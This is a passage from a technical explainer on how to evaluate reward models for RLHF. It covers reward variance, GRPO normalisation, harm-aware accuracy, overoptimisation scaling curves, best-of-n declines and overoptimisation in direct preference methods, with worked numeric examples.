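Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment in four ways with the smaller Pythia-1B. Reward variance still predicted the gain in proxy reward, but it predicted the gain in reference reward much less well.

| Experiment | Variance and proxy gain | Variance and reference gain | Variance with accuracy, and reference gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
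| Pythia-1B | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, different imitation data | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B, different reference reward | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, different scaling of rewards | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.81 |

In the run with different imitation data, the policy had first imitated answers from the reward models' own training set. On-policy and off-policy answers were then more alike, and the five proxies had similar variances, between 0.685 and 0.755. The researchers suggest that the proxies therefore differed too little for variance to predict the outcome.

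In the run with different scaling, each reward function's scores were divided by the square root of its average variance within prompts. Every reward function then had an average variance of 1 during training, so none had an advantage according to the theorem. Yet the variances from the original scaling still had a correlation of 0.94 with the proxy gain, so something other than the average must be involved. One possibility is how the variance is spread across prompts. After rescaling, half of the shrunken reward's prompts have a variance of about 2 and the other half have almost none, so the policy learns almost nothing from that second half even though the average is 1.

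### Different policies, different reward models

Because reward variance depends on which answers the policy gives, the same reward model can suit one policy and not another. Suppose a policy gives a good answer P 20% of the time and an equally good answer Q 0.01% of the time. A reward model that scores P at 1 and everything else at −1 has a variance of 0.64. One that scores Q at 1 and everything else at −1 has a variance of 0.0004, and a minimum training time about 12 times as long. For a policy that usually gives Q and rarely P, the second reward model is better. Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this for policies with a separate weight for each answer.

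They also tested it with four public reward models and six policies. The table shows the gain in reference reward after two epochs, with each reward model's score on the original RewardBench in the first row.

| Policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench score | 90.9 | 88.4 | 74.5 | 65.4 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.148 | **0.176** | 0.173 | 0.108 |
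| Pythia-2.8B | **0.167** | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.278 | 0.280 | **0.320** | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | **0.272** | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | **0.124** | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | **0.099** | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

The best reward model changes from row to row. For Llama-3.2-1B, RM-Tulu-V2-8B was clearly the best, though it ranked third on RewardBench. But the top-ranked model on RewardBench was the best for four of the six policies, including all three of the larger ones, so a general ranking was still fairly useful. Some of the differences are too small to trust. In the last row, the four gains lie within 0.008 of each other, and repeated runs typically varied by 0.004 to 0.007.

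The Instruct policies had already been through their developer's full training. All four reward models separated these policies' answers less than those of the other Llama policies, with variances of 0.25 to 0.34 against 0.40 to 0.64. Low variance here doesn't necessarily indicate a flaw in the reward model, because if a policy already answers a question correctly every time, a good reward model should give all its answers about the same score.

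### High variance with low accuracy

For all six policies, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance and produced the largest gain in proxy reward. It was also the least accurate on the policies' own answers, at 64 to 68%, and it never produced the largest gain in reference reward. With Llama-3.2-1B as the policy, optimising against RM-Gemma-2B raised the proxy reward by 0.90 and the reference reward by 0.27, while optimising against RM-Tulu-V2-8B raised them by 0.74 and 0.32.

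A reward model that gave random scores would do even better on this metric. Its scores would vary only within prompts, so their variance after rescaling would be about 1, well above any figure in these experiments. Averaging variance with accuracy doesn't solve the problem, despite the correlation of 0.94. The random model, with an accuracy of 50%, would average 0.75, while the best of the seven reward functions averages 0.66. The combined figure is therefore useful only for comparing reward models that have already passed an accuracy test.

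When Razin and colleagues trained for longer with a proxy, the reference reward rose quickly at first but levelled off sooner than it did with ArmoRM, and sometimes fell. Policies trained with accurate reward models generally reached the same reference reward at a lower KL divergence from the initial policy, so the proxies' early lead came partly from moving the policy further.

### Methods that divide by the spread

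GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used policy gradient method, samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The division removes the scale of the scores, so the bold model loses its 30-fold advantage. In the four-answer example, the cautious model's scores become −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3, and the bold model's become −0.7, −1.2, 0.4 and 1.4. The reference reward initially rises about 15% faster with the cautious model.

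*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two answers per prompt, the division leaves only the sign of the difference between their scores. The better-scoring answer gets the same push whether it leads by 0.001 or by 10. Razin and colleagues' GRPO experiments appear to have used two answers per prompt, so the size of the score gaps could hardly have affected those runs.

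RM-Gemma-2B nevertheless produced the largest proxy gain for all three policies trained with GRPO. The correlation between variance and proxy gain is therefore weaker evidence for the theory than it seems, since the same pattern appeared when the proposed cause was largely absent. RM-Gemma-2B's gain may be larger partly because the same improvement in ranking produces a larger gain when a reward model's scores are widely spaced. But this explains only part of the difference. For Llama-3.2-1B, RM-Gemma-2B's proxy gain was 2.0 times GRM-Gemma-2-2B's, and still 1.8 times after dividing each gain by the standard deviation within prompts. RM-Gemma-2B may also reward something a policy can easily change, such as length.

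In these runs, a reward model's variance did not predict how much the reference reward rose. Pythia-1B made its largest gain, 0.131, with the lowest-variance reward model, and the four gains for Llama-3.2-1B were too close to rank.

Dividing by the spread only partly helps when nearly all the answers get the same score, which is common when right answers score 1 and wrong answers score 0. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that GRPO's update is still proportional to the standard deviation in this case. The standard deviation is 0.1 if 1% of answers are right and 0.5 if half are, so the update is about a fifth as large in the first case for the same difference between right and wrong answers. Without the division, it would be about a twenty-fifth as large. This fits the claim in *MMR1* (2025) that prompts with higher variance still guarantee larger minimum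 improvements under GRPO.

At a 1% success rate, 92% of groups of eight would contain no right answer, and those groups provide no signal. Groups with only right answers provide none either. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) examines what happens if engineers add artificial wrong answers to a group of right ones. The scores vary again, and adding more wrong answers increases the push on each right answer, but larger pushes don't improve performance.

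With learned rewards, small differences between scores may be noise. Suppose random error adds a standard deviation of 0.05 to the scores. On a prompt where the answers' true rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, noise makes up 1% of the total variance. On a prompt where the true standard deviation is 0.02, noise makes up 86%, yet GRPO gives both prompts equally large updates because it divides by the standard deviation of each prompt's scores. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum error in GRPO's estimated gradient is inversely proportional to the reward variance. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), removing the division improved results with noisy learned scores and made little difference with rare, noise-free rewards.

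Ge and Liang (2026) prove in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* that, under mild conditions, the division speeds up training by adapting the step size to each prompt. In their mathematics experiments, however, methods with and without it were statistically indistinguishable for 7-billion-parameter models. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) removed both the division and an adjustment for answer length when training a one-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. Accuracy was 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, against 52.6% for standard GRPO, a difference no larger than the variation between runs.

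*Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) tries to raise the variance directly by adjusting the scores before GRPO uses them. It cites Razin and colleagues' theorem as proof that this makes training faster. The theorem doesn't prove this, because lowering the minimum possible training time doesn't guarantee that training will take less time. GRPO also divides the scores by their standard deviation, which cancels any increase in variance from scaling alone, so any benefit would have to come from changing the relative distances between scores.

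### Checking variance before a training run

The team with 10,000 comparisons can measure reward variance by generating and scoring 5,000 answers. It should first reject any reward model with poor accuracy on the policy's own answers, then compare the variances of the rest using the same prompts and policy. No set threshold makes a variance high enough. ArmoRM's own variance was only 0.256, and the experiments don't support choosing between reward models with variances of, say, 0.55 and 0.60.

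Examining the prompts with the least spread is probably more useful than looking at the average. Ten answers give only a rough estimate of each prompt's variance, so the team could sample 50 answers to each of the 20 prompts with the least spread and read some of them. If the answers to a prompt are equally good, the reward model is right to score them alike. If some are clearly better, the reward model is missing an important difference, and the team could include those answers in the next batch of comparisons. If the team switches from PPO to GRPO, it should instead look for groups with identical scores and for prompts where the gaps are so small that the reward model's ranking may be arbitrary.

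## Counting only the ranking errors that harm training

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang and colleagues work out which ranking mistakes affect policy gradient training and propose an accuracy score meant to count only those.

### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

The argument starts from the simple policy used to explain reward variance, in which each answer has its own weight. That weight changes at a rate equal to the answer's probability times the gap between its score and the average score, so weights grow fastest for answers that are likely and score above average.

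Suppose the average score is 0.5, and a reward model ranks two bad answers in the wrong order, scoring them 0 and 0.2. Both scores are below the average, so training still lowers both answers' weights, as it should. A mistake on a very unlikely answer also changes little at first. If the policy gives an answer once in 10,000 times, even a score 2 points above the average changes that answer's weight at a rate of only 0.0002.

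| Error in the proxy reward | Usual effect on training |
|---|---|
| A bad answer scores higher than the best one | The policy can settle on the bad answer |
| A likely bad answer scores above the average but below the best one | Training can stall |
| Two answers that both score below the average are in the wrong order | Little |
| A very unlikely answer has the wrong score | Little, unless training is long |
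| A likely, mediocre answer scores below the average | Training can speed up |

The last row is the surprising one, because the reward model is wrong about the answer and the policy can be better for it.

### How a mediocre answer stalls training

Shang and colleagues illustrate this with five possible answers. The best has a reference score of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and three bad ones have −1 each. In one version, the starting policy gives the best answer 5% of the time, the mediocre one 50% and each bad one 15%, so the average score is 0. The table shows how fast each weight changes at the start of training, first with the correct scores and then with a proxy that scores the mediocre answer at −1.

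| Answer | Starting probability | Change in weight, correct scores | Change in weight, mediocre answer underrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 5% | 0.05 | 0.095 |
| Mediocre | 50% | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| Each bad answer | 15% | −0.15 | −0.015 |

With the correct scores, the mediocre answer's weight grows eight times as fast as the best answer's. Because probabilities must sum to 100%, the best answer becomes less likely even though it scores well above the average. Once the policy gives the mediocre answer 99% of the time and the best one 1%, the average score is about 0.8 and the best answer's weight grows at only 0.002, a twenty-fifth of its initial rate, so the policy can eventually shift to the best answer, but very slowly.

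When the proxy underrates the mediocre answer, the policy moves straight towards the best one. But the average reference reward falls slightly at first, because the policy gives up mediocre answers faster than it gains excellent ones. A short training run would therefore do better with the correct scores.

Training reaches the best answer sooner with the faulty scores, even though reward variance at the start is higher with the correct ones (0.82 versus 0.19). Choosing between the two by initial variance would therefore be a mistake here. With the correct scores, the variance collapses later, when nearly every answer is the mediocre one.

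*Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) had already described a version of this problem. It proved that training through softmax, the function that turns weights into probabilities, must be sensitive to the starting weights. Shang and colleagues add a proof of how long the delay can be. If p is the starting probability of the best answer, then for small p, training takes time at least proportional to p^(−14/13) with the correct scores, but at most proportional to 1/p with the mediocre answer underrated. The difference between the two times grows without limit as p shrinks, but the guaranteed ratio grows only as p^(−1/13), or about threefold when p falls by a factor of a million.

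### What the proof assumes

The proof covers training on a single prompt with exact gradients, very small steps and no KL penalty. It also assumes that all the bad answers have the same score, that the best answer starts out rare, and that changing one answer's weight doesn't affect the others. Simulations with sampled answers instead of exact gradients showed the same stall.

The assumption about separate weights is the least realistic, since a language model uses the same weights for all its answers. Shang and colleagues therefore also analyse policies in which answers share features. If making the mediocre answer more likely tends to make the best one less likely, the stall gets worse and can be permanent. If the two answers are very similar, learning the mediocre one helps the policy learn the best one, and underrating it may stop the policy from ever doing so. A decent summary and an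 excellent one probably have a lot in common, so deliberately marking down decent summaries would be a mistake.

There is some evidence of stalling in real language models. Shang and colleagues added two instructions to each prompt, such as starting with a verb and including exactly 13 numbers, and trained small models with GRPO. One version of the reward gave half a point for each instruction the model followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier for the starting model, it could end up learning only that one with partial credit, but could learn both with the all-or-nothing reward. However, in about half the all-or-nothing runs in the main setting, the model learned neither instruction, apparently because too few of its answers followed both for it to start improving. With other pairs that included one easy instruction, models given partial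 credit learned both quickly.

The stall also depends on the training method. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (2026) cites earlier work showing that ordinary policy gradient can take exponentially long to leave a poor answer once it has concentrated on it. The paper proposes adjusting each answer's influence on the update using the product of its margin over the average and its surprisal (minus the logarithm of its probability), so that a rare answer that beats the average counts for more. In the limiting case the paper analyses, the escape time grows only with the logarithm of the starting probability ratio. An error that stalls one training method may therefore do little harm with another.

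### Calculating harm-aware accuracy

Harm-aware accuracy puts part of this theory into a test. Each test example has one preferred answer and one or more dispreferred answers. Engineers also sample answers from the policy to the same prompt (Shang and colleagues used 10) and average their proxy scores. The example counts as correct if

highest score of a dispreferred answer < larger of (preferred answer's score, policy's average score)

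Suppose the reward model gives the preferred answer a score of 0.3, and the policy's answers score 0.5 on average. If the dispreferred answer scores 0.4, the reward model has ranked the pair wrongly, but the example counts as correct because 0.4 is below the average. If the dispreferred answer scores 0.7, the example counts as wrong, because training would make answers like it more likely. Plain accuracy counts both cases as wrong.

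The score is never lower than plain accuracy, and guessing gets more than 50%. Suppose the listed answers resemble the policy's own and a reward model scores them at random. The dispreferred answer then scores above the average half the time, and in three-quarters of those cases it also scores above the preferred answer. The reward model is therefore wrong on 37.5% of examples and gets 62.5%. A reward model that ordered every pair wrongly would still get 25%, from the pairs in which both answers score below the average.

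A weighted version gives more weight to examples whose answers the policy is more likely to produce. Each example's weight is the product of the probabilities that the policy gives to its answers. A long answer's probability is extremely small, so Shang and colleagues use the typical probability per token instead. If the two answers in one example have per-token probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, the weight is 0.2. With 0.3 and 0.2 it is 0.06, so the first example counts about three times as much. Without the per-token adjustment, a few short answers could dominate the score. But the theory uses the probability of the whole answer, so the adjusted metric follows it less closely.

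### Thirteen reward models and four policies

To test the metric, Shang and colleagues trained four policies with up to 3 billion parameters on about 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts. They ran RLOO, the policy gradient method from the variance experiments, with each of 13 public reward models and repeated every run three times. ArmoRM again provided the reference reward. They put the proxy scores on a common scale within each batch and calculated the accuracies on 500 of the training prompts.

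They used Spearman's correlation to compare each metric with the gain in reference reward. They also measured how much of that gain an engineer would lose by choosing the reward model that scored highest on the metric, as a share of the largest gain from any of the 13. If the best reward model raised the reference reward by 0.374 and the chosen one by 0.278, the loss is 26%. The table gives the results, recalculated from the published figures.

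| Policy | Correlation, plain accuracy | Correlation, harm-aware accuracy | Loss, plain accuracy | Loss, harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.1 | 0.3 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.1 | 0.4 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.2 | −0.2 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3% | 3% |

Shang and colleagues conclude that the harm-aware score usually predicts better, but even its correlations stay below 0.4 and can be negative. The improvement comes almost entirely from the two Llama policies. For Qwen, the new rule changed the verdict on at most 2 of the 500 examples for any reward model, and the 13 reward models rank in exactly the same order under both metrics. Qwen3-1.7B-Base has had no training as an assistant, so probably few of the listed answers score below its average answer.

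With 13 reward models, a Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.56 to be significant at the 5% level, and none of these correlations does. The drop in loss to 0% also depends on a narrow margin. For the larger Llama policy, the best reward model got 465 of the 500 examples right under the new rule and the one that plain accuracy would have chosen got 463, so two different verdicts would have erased the advantage.

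Weighting by probability raised the correlation for OLMo from −0.2 to 0.1, but lowered it slightly for Qwen and the smaller Llama policy. Shang and colleagues infer that unlikely answers are not the main reason plain accuracy predicts poorly.

Neither metric predicted the failure of one reward model, internlm2-1_8b-reward, on the smaller Llama policy. It produced the largest gain of all for OLMo, but it lowered the Llama policy's reference reward by 1.9, while nearly every other reward model raised it by about 0.4. A GPT model that compared the Llama policy's answers before and after training preferred the trained ones only 0.9% of the time. Yet the reward model's harm-aware accuracy for that policy was 85.0%, the same as that of a reward model that worked well.

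### Changing the prompts or the reference reward

The source of the test prompts made a large difference. When Shang and colleagues calculated the accuracies on RewardBench 2 instead of the training prompts, plain accuracy correlated negatively with the gain for three of the four policies, at about −0.9 for OLMo. Malik and colleagues had also found that RewardBench 2 predicted policy gradient results much worse than best-of-n results.

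Changing the reference reward had an even larger effect. With a Skywork reward model as the reference and the smaller Llama model as the policy, the published correlations are 0.8 for plain accuracy and 0.9 for the harm-aware version. However, five of the 13 reward models belong to the same Skywork family as the reference, and those five produced the five largest gains. Both metrics may mostly be detecting which reward models are related to the reference.

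Shang and colleagues also had a GPT model judge the policies. For the larger Llama policy, training with the reward model that had the highest plain accuracy gave the lowest win rate against the starting policy (64.6%), while training with the least accurate one gave the highest (76.9%). Harm-aware accuracy predicted these win rates hardly any better, as both metrics had a correlation with them close to zero. However, each win rate comes from a single training run.

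### When every listed answer scores below the average

Suppose a reward model adds 5 points to any answer that ends with an offer of further help, and the policy ends nearly all its answers that way. If the listed answers come from other models that don't make this offer, they will all score below the policy's average. Every example then counts as correct, so the harm-aware accuracy is 100% even if the reward model orders the listed answers at random or backwards.

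The definition also ignores some errors that do matter. In the earlier case, the preferred answer scored 0.3, the dispreferred one 0.4 and the policy's average was 0.5. If the preferred answer deserves 0.9, training will make it less likely when it should make it more likely. In theory, an error below the average is harmless when the answer deserves a below-average score, but the metric checks only whether the dispreferred answer scored low. Shang and colleagues present the metric as a way to find errors that are unlikely to be harmful, since nobody has the true scores needed to be sure.

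Engineers can catch the extreme case by reporting the harm-aware score alongside plain accuracy and the share of examples in which every answer scores below the average. A harm-aware accuracy of 95% means little if plain accuracy is 55% and every answer scores below the average in 80% of examples.

A stronger check is to measure ranking on the policy's own answers, some of which must score at or above their average. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) did this throughout training for tasks with an answer key, using 25,600 answers per run. Its reward ranked answers to the same prompt better than a comparison reward, and the gap between reward and true accuracy stayed flat as the policy changed. But the better ranking affected only a minority of updates, because many groups of answers gave the policy almost no signal under either reward. Without an answer key, a team would have to pay people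 to label the policy's answers or rely on a reference reward.

Those labels are most useful for the highest-scoring answers. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that accuracy among high-reward answers is critical to the result of training, and tests this with rewards based on rubrics (written lists of criteria). Refining the rubrics by comparing excellent answers raised agreement with the reference judge on strong answers from 40.3% to as much as 49.2%, and the policies improved in a similar pattern. Comparing merely good answers helped more with weaker answers. Harm-aware accuracy sets its threshold at the starting policy's average, which becomes too low as the policy improves.

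Shang and colleagues removed examples whose answers had the same reference score, so a reward model could get a perfect score on their test and still prefer one of two equally good answers. *Discretizing Reward Models* argues that such preferences are more than noise, because a policy can learn to exploit them. For example, if a reward model consistently gives the longer of two equally good answers a higher score, the policy can raise its reward by writing more without improving its answers.

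The team with 10,000 comparisons could test whether the errors that the new rule ignores are harmless. Its reward model got 292 of the 1,000 held-out pairs wrong. Suppose that in 80 of these, both answers score below the policy's average. The team could ask people to compare the preferred answer in each of the 80 pairs with a fresh answer from the policy. If people mostly choose the fresh answer, the reward model correctly scored the preferred one below the average. If they mostly choose the preferred answer, training on this reward model would teach the policy to avoid answers that people like, and those errors should count.

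## Measuring what is lost as optimisation goes on

All the metrics so far are meant to predict what will happen when engineers optimise a policy against a reward model. The most direct test is to optimise in steps and check after each one whether the answers are still getting better. This takes more resources than the other tests, but it shows when to stop.

### Running the test

At each step, engineers record the average proxy reward, the average reference reward (or people's judgements of fresh answers), and the KL divergence from the starting policy. For policy gradient training, they save the policy at regular intervals and sample each saved version's answers to the same held-out prompts. They subtract the starting policy's average from each reward so both curves begin at 0.

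Best-of-n takes less compute to test because the same pool of answers can be used for every n. Suppose a pool has four answers with reference rewards of 0, 1, 3 and 2, listed from the lowest proxy score to the highest. A random answer averages 1.5. Best-of-2 could draw any of six pairs. The answer with the highest proxy score is chosen from three of them, the next from two and the next from one, for an average of (3 × 2 + 2 × 3 + 1 × 1) / 6, or 2.17. Best-of-3 averages 2.25, and best-of-4 always returns the last answer, which has a reward of 2. The average reference reward peaks at n = 3.

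The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

which gives 1.84 for 16 samples. This is an upper limit on the true divergence. If a policy has only two possible answers, each with a probability of 50%, no amount of sampling can take the KL divergence above ln 2, or 0.69, while the formula keeps growing with n. The two are close when the policy rarely repeats an answer.

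Three numbers summarise the curves. The peak reference reward is the highest that this reward model can produce with this policy and method. The KL at the peak shows how far the policy can be optimised against the reward model before the reference reward starts to fall. The gap between the proxy and reference rewards beyond the peak shows how misleading the proxy has become. The normalised drop ratio described earlier compares only the end points of training, so it can't show whether stopping sooner would have helped.

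### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues, whose 2022 experiment with a reference reward in place of people was described at the start, found that two simple formulas fit the reference reward. Both use d, the square root of the KL divergence:

best-of-n: reward = d × (α − β × d)

policy gradient: reward = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α sets how fast the reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. This β is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient in the training objective. The values of α and β differ between the two formulas and from one reward model to another.

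For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β), with height α²/(4β). With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4, or about 147 samples. The table continues this example, assuming that the proxy reward rises by 1 for each unit of d.

| d | KL divergence | Samples (n) | Proxy reward | Reference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 2 | 1.00 |
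| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 4 | 0 |

Best-of-n achieves three-quarters of the possible gain with six samples, and it takes 22,000 samples before a quarter of the possible gain is lost again. It is therefore fairly safe at the sample sizes most people can run, at least with a reward model like this one.

For policy gradient training, the reward peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is 1.36, at a KL divergence of 7.4. Lowering β to 0.4 raises the peak to 1.79 and moves it to a KL divergence of 20. A modest improvement in the reward model can thus allow much more training. As Gao and colleagues note, the formula can't hold very close to the start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

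They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it still held. This is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward.

The curves average over many prompts, and single prompts can look quite different. One prompt in the study was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" As the number of samples grew, the proxy score of the chosen answer rose throughout, but its reference score fell and then rose. With 10 samples, the reward model picked "A sponge", which had a reference score of 0.48. With 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, at −0.34, and with 30,000, an answer about potholes, at 0.55.

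### What moves the peak

Larger reward models were more robust to optimisation. With the policy and the data fixed, β fell smoothly as the reward model grew. For policy gradient training, a single value of α fitted every reward model size, so the whole benefit of size appeared in β.

Gao and colleagues suggest that α and β reflect different kinds of error. Random noise in the proxy lowers α, but under the simple assumptions described earlier it can't make the reference reward fall. They attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, longer answers may always have been better in the training comparisons, so the reward model keeps giving longer answers higher scores well past the point where extra length helps.

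More comparisons also raised the reference reward and reduced overoptimisation, although α and β followed no clear trend. There was weak evidence that reward models with the same held-out log loss withstand optimisation equally well, whether they reached that loss through size or through data. If that is right, held-out log loss is an easy way to guess which reward model will withstand more optimisation, at least when the labels are as clean as in this experiment.

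Increasing the policy from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters hardly changed the KL at the peak or the gap between the rewards. The larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started out better. A KL penalty worked no better than stopping training early, since it only stopped the policy at an earlier point on the same curve. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

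### How the peak grows with more comparisons

In their September 2026 paper, Aouad and colleagues supply the missing trend for data. Their experiments, described earlier, found that the peak reference reward grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They also derive this trend from a simplified model in which the reference rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution. The gain over the starting policy can't exceed

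σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of the reference reward, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all answers that could be replies to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, so optimising harder can't make up for too few comparisons.

Suppose σ is 1, p is 0.01 and the team has its 9,000 training comparisons. The second term is then 5.2 and the gain is at most 3.2. Optimising past a KL divergence of 5.2, which best-of-n reaches at about 490 samples, can't raise this limit and risks overoptimisation. With 18,000 comparisons, the limit rises by only 6%, to 3.4, but the number of samples worth drawing doubles to about 980. Nobody knows p for a real dataset, so the team can't use the formula to choose n. The theory also allows for slower growth with M, because the proxy that Aouad and colleagues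 construct to show that the trend is achievable has √M where the upper limit has M.

The experiments tested the height of the peak, not the KL at which it occurs. For the smallest proxies, they couldn't distinguish the square root of the logarithm from the logarithm itself. For proxies with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and noise-free labels, the square-root version fitted significantly better. With noisy labels, the two were again hard to tell apart. For the smallest proxy, the square-root version explained 95.1% of the variation and the plain logarithm 95.4%.

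The trend also held when the researchers replaced best-of-n with a reweighting of the sampled answers that imitates training with a KL penalty. It has not been tested with a trained policy or with human labels.

### When best-of-n declines

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that best-of-n can get worse with more samples only if the reference reward falls somewhere as the proxy score rises.

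Suppose the bottom 90% of answers by proxy score have an average reference reward of 0.5. The next 9% average 0.9, and the top 1% average 0.2 because they exploit a flaw in the reward model. Best-of-16 returns a top-1% answer only 15% of the time and averages 0.72. Best-of-64 returns such an answer 47% of the time and averages 0.57, and best-of-256 averages 0.25.

If the proxy is the reference reward plus independent noise, any decline in the reference reward depends on how often the noise is extreme. With normally distributed noise, best-of-n keeps improving. If huge errors are more common, a very high score eventually stops being evidence of a good answer, and the reference reward returns to the average for a random answer. It can end up below that average if the noise is instead largest on bad answers.

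Gui and colleagues looked for declines in accuracy in a public collection with 32 answers to each prompt. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers. In 6 of the 65 combinations, the highest-scoring eighth of answers were less accurate than average, and all six involved the same coding task. With Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at best-of-2 and had fallen 5.9 percentage points by best-of-32. With three others, choosing by score reduced accuracy from the start. Best-of-32 with InternLM2-7B, for example, was 17.1 points less accurate than picking an answer at random.

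As a remedy, they tested a maximum n, using half of the prompts to choose it and the other half to see whether it helped. The limit raised accuracy over best-of-32 by 9.2 points in the six bad combinations and by 0.9 points across all 65. Ordinary ranking accuracy identified the combinations that needed a limit about as well as looking at the top-scoring answers did, but it can't be used to set the limit.

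These results are reassuring only up to 32 samples (a KL divergence of 2.5). In one of their simulations, the reward was still rising at n = 512, even though the theory guaranteed that it would eventually fall, so a curve that rises to the end of the pool is no evidence about what happens with more samples.

### Degree of overoptimisation

A single number would make it easier to compare reward models. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, propose the degree of overoptimisation, written γ:

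γ = area between the proxy and reference curves / area under the reference curve

They fit Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula to both rewards and plot the curves against d. A γ of 0 means the curves coincide.

In the earlier example, the area under the reference curve from d = 0 to 2 is 1.33 and the area between the curves is 0.67, so γ is 0.5. If the range extends to d = 3, both areas are 2.25 and γ is 1. Two values of γ are therefore comparable only if they cover the same range, with the rewards on a common scale. The name is also slightly misleading, because γ is already 0.5 at d = 2, where the reference reward has just reached its peak and none of the gain has been lost. γ measures how far the proxy misstates progress, which is also how the survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) defines overoptimisation. An engineer deciding when to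 stop optimising needs to know where the reference reward peaks instead.

Kim and colleagues measured γ for 14 public reward models on mathematics problems, where a correct answer can serve as the reference. As expected, γ strongly predicted best-of-64 performance, since it is itself derived from best-of-n. More usefully, it also explained over 70% of the variation in PPO results.

Calculating γ took more than 500,000 scores per reward model (1,024 answers to each of 500 problems), so Kim and colleagues looked for a test that needed fewer scores but would give similar results. They tried 16 designs, and the table shows how much of the variation in γ some of them explained for one policy. A reward model passes an example if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one.

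| Correct answers | Wrong answers | Variation in γ explained |
|---|---|---|
| One written by a person | One from GPT-4 before RLHF | 3% |
| The same solution rewritten by GPT-4o | One from GPT-4 before RLHF | 18% |
| The same solution rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a random model | 82% |
| The same solution rewritten by GPT-4o | Three style variants of one GPT-4o answer | 21% |
| The same solution rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine from random models | 94% |
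| Three from random models | Three from random models | 94% |

The first row is the format of the mathematics section of the original RewardBench. This format did badly at least partly because the human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the rewritten ones 407, so a reward model could separate right from wrong by length. Drawing wrong answers from many models helped far more than writing one wrong answer in three styles. The three versions contain the same kind of mistake, but a reward model has to score many kinds during optimisation.

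The benchmark design that tracked γ best was not the best predictor of PPO results. A design that explained about 90% of the variation in γ explained 74% of the variation in PPO results, while another explained more than 83%. Kim and colleagues therefore warn against making γ the target when designing benchmarks. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin, because with 14 reward models the 95% interval around 83% runs from about 54% to 94%.

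### Training without a separate reward model

Direct Preference Optimization and similar methods overoptimise even though they have no separate reward model to act as a proxy. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using three such methods and seven strengths of KL constraint. They then used GPT-4 to compare the policies' summaries with those in the dataset. As the KL divergence increased, the policies' win rate rose and then fell.

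With loose constraints, policies often did best after training on only a quarter of the comparisons, then got worse while the KL divergence kept growing. The smallest policy overoptimised almost immediately. IPO, which aims for a fixed margin between the two answers instead of an ever larger one, was the least affected method.

Gao and colleagues' policy gradient formula fitted the win rates well, with half the typical error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d fitted about as well as the formula, so the fit doesn't show that the formula's logarithm is right. *RePO* (2025) reports that the formula also describes a newer direct method, with d replaced by the margin between the preferred and dispreferred answers.

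Direct training has an implicit reward, proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one. Engineers can therefore calculate how accurately this reward ranks answers, but that accuracy is a poor guide to when to stop training. Rafailov and colleagues found no discernible link between ranking accuracy and win rate among policies of the same size.

A small example shows how the decline could happen. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, all equally likely at first, and the dataset contains two contradictory comparisons between the first and the second. The training penalty is lowest when those two answers are equally probable. Probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% meet this condition, but so do 10%, 10% and 80%, which put most of the probability on an answer that nobody judged. In a test with one comparison and a tiny artificial language, all three methods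 moved substantial probability onto sequences outside the data.

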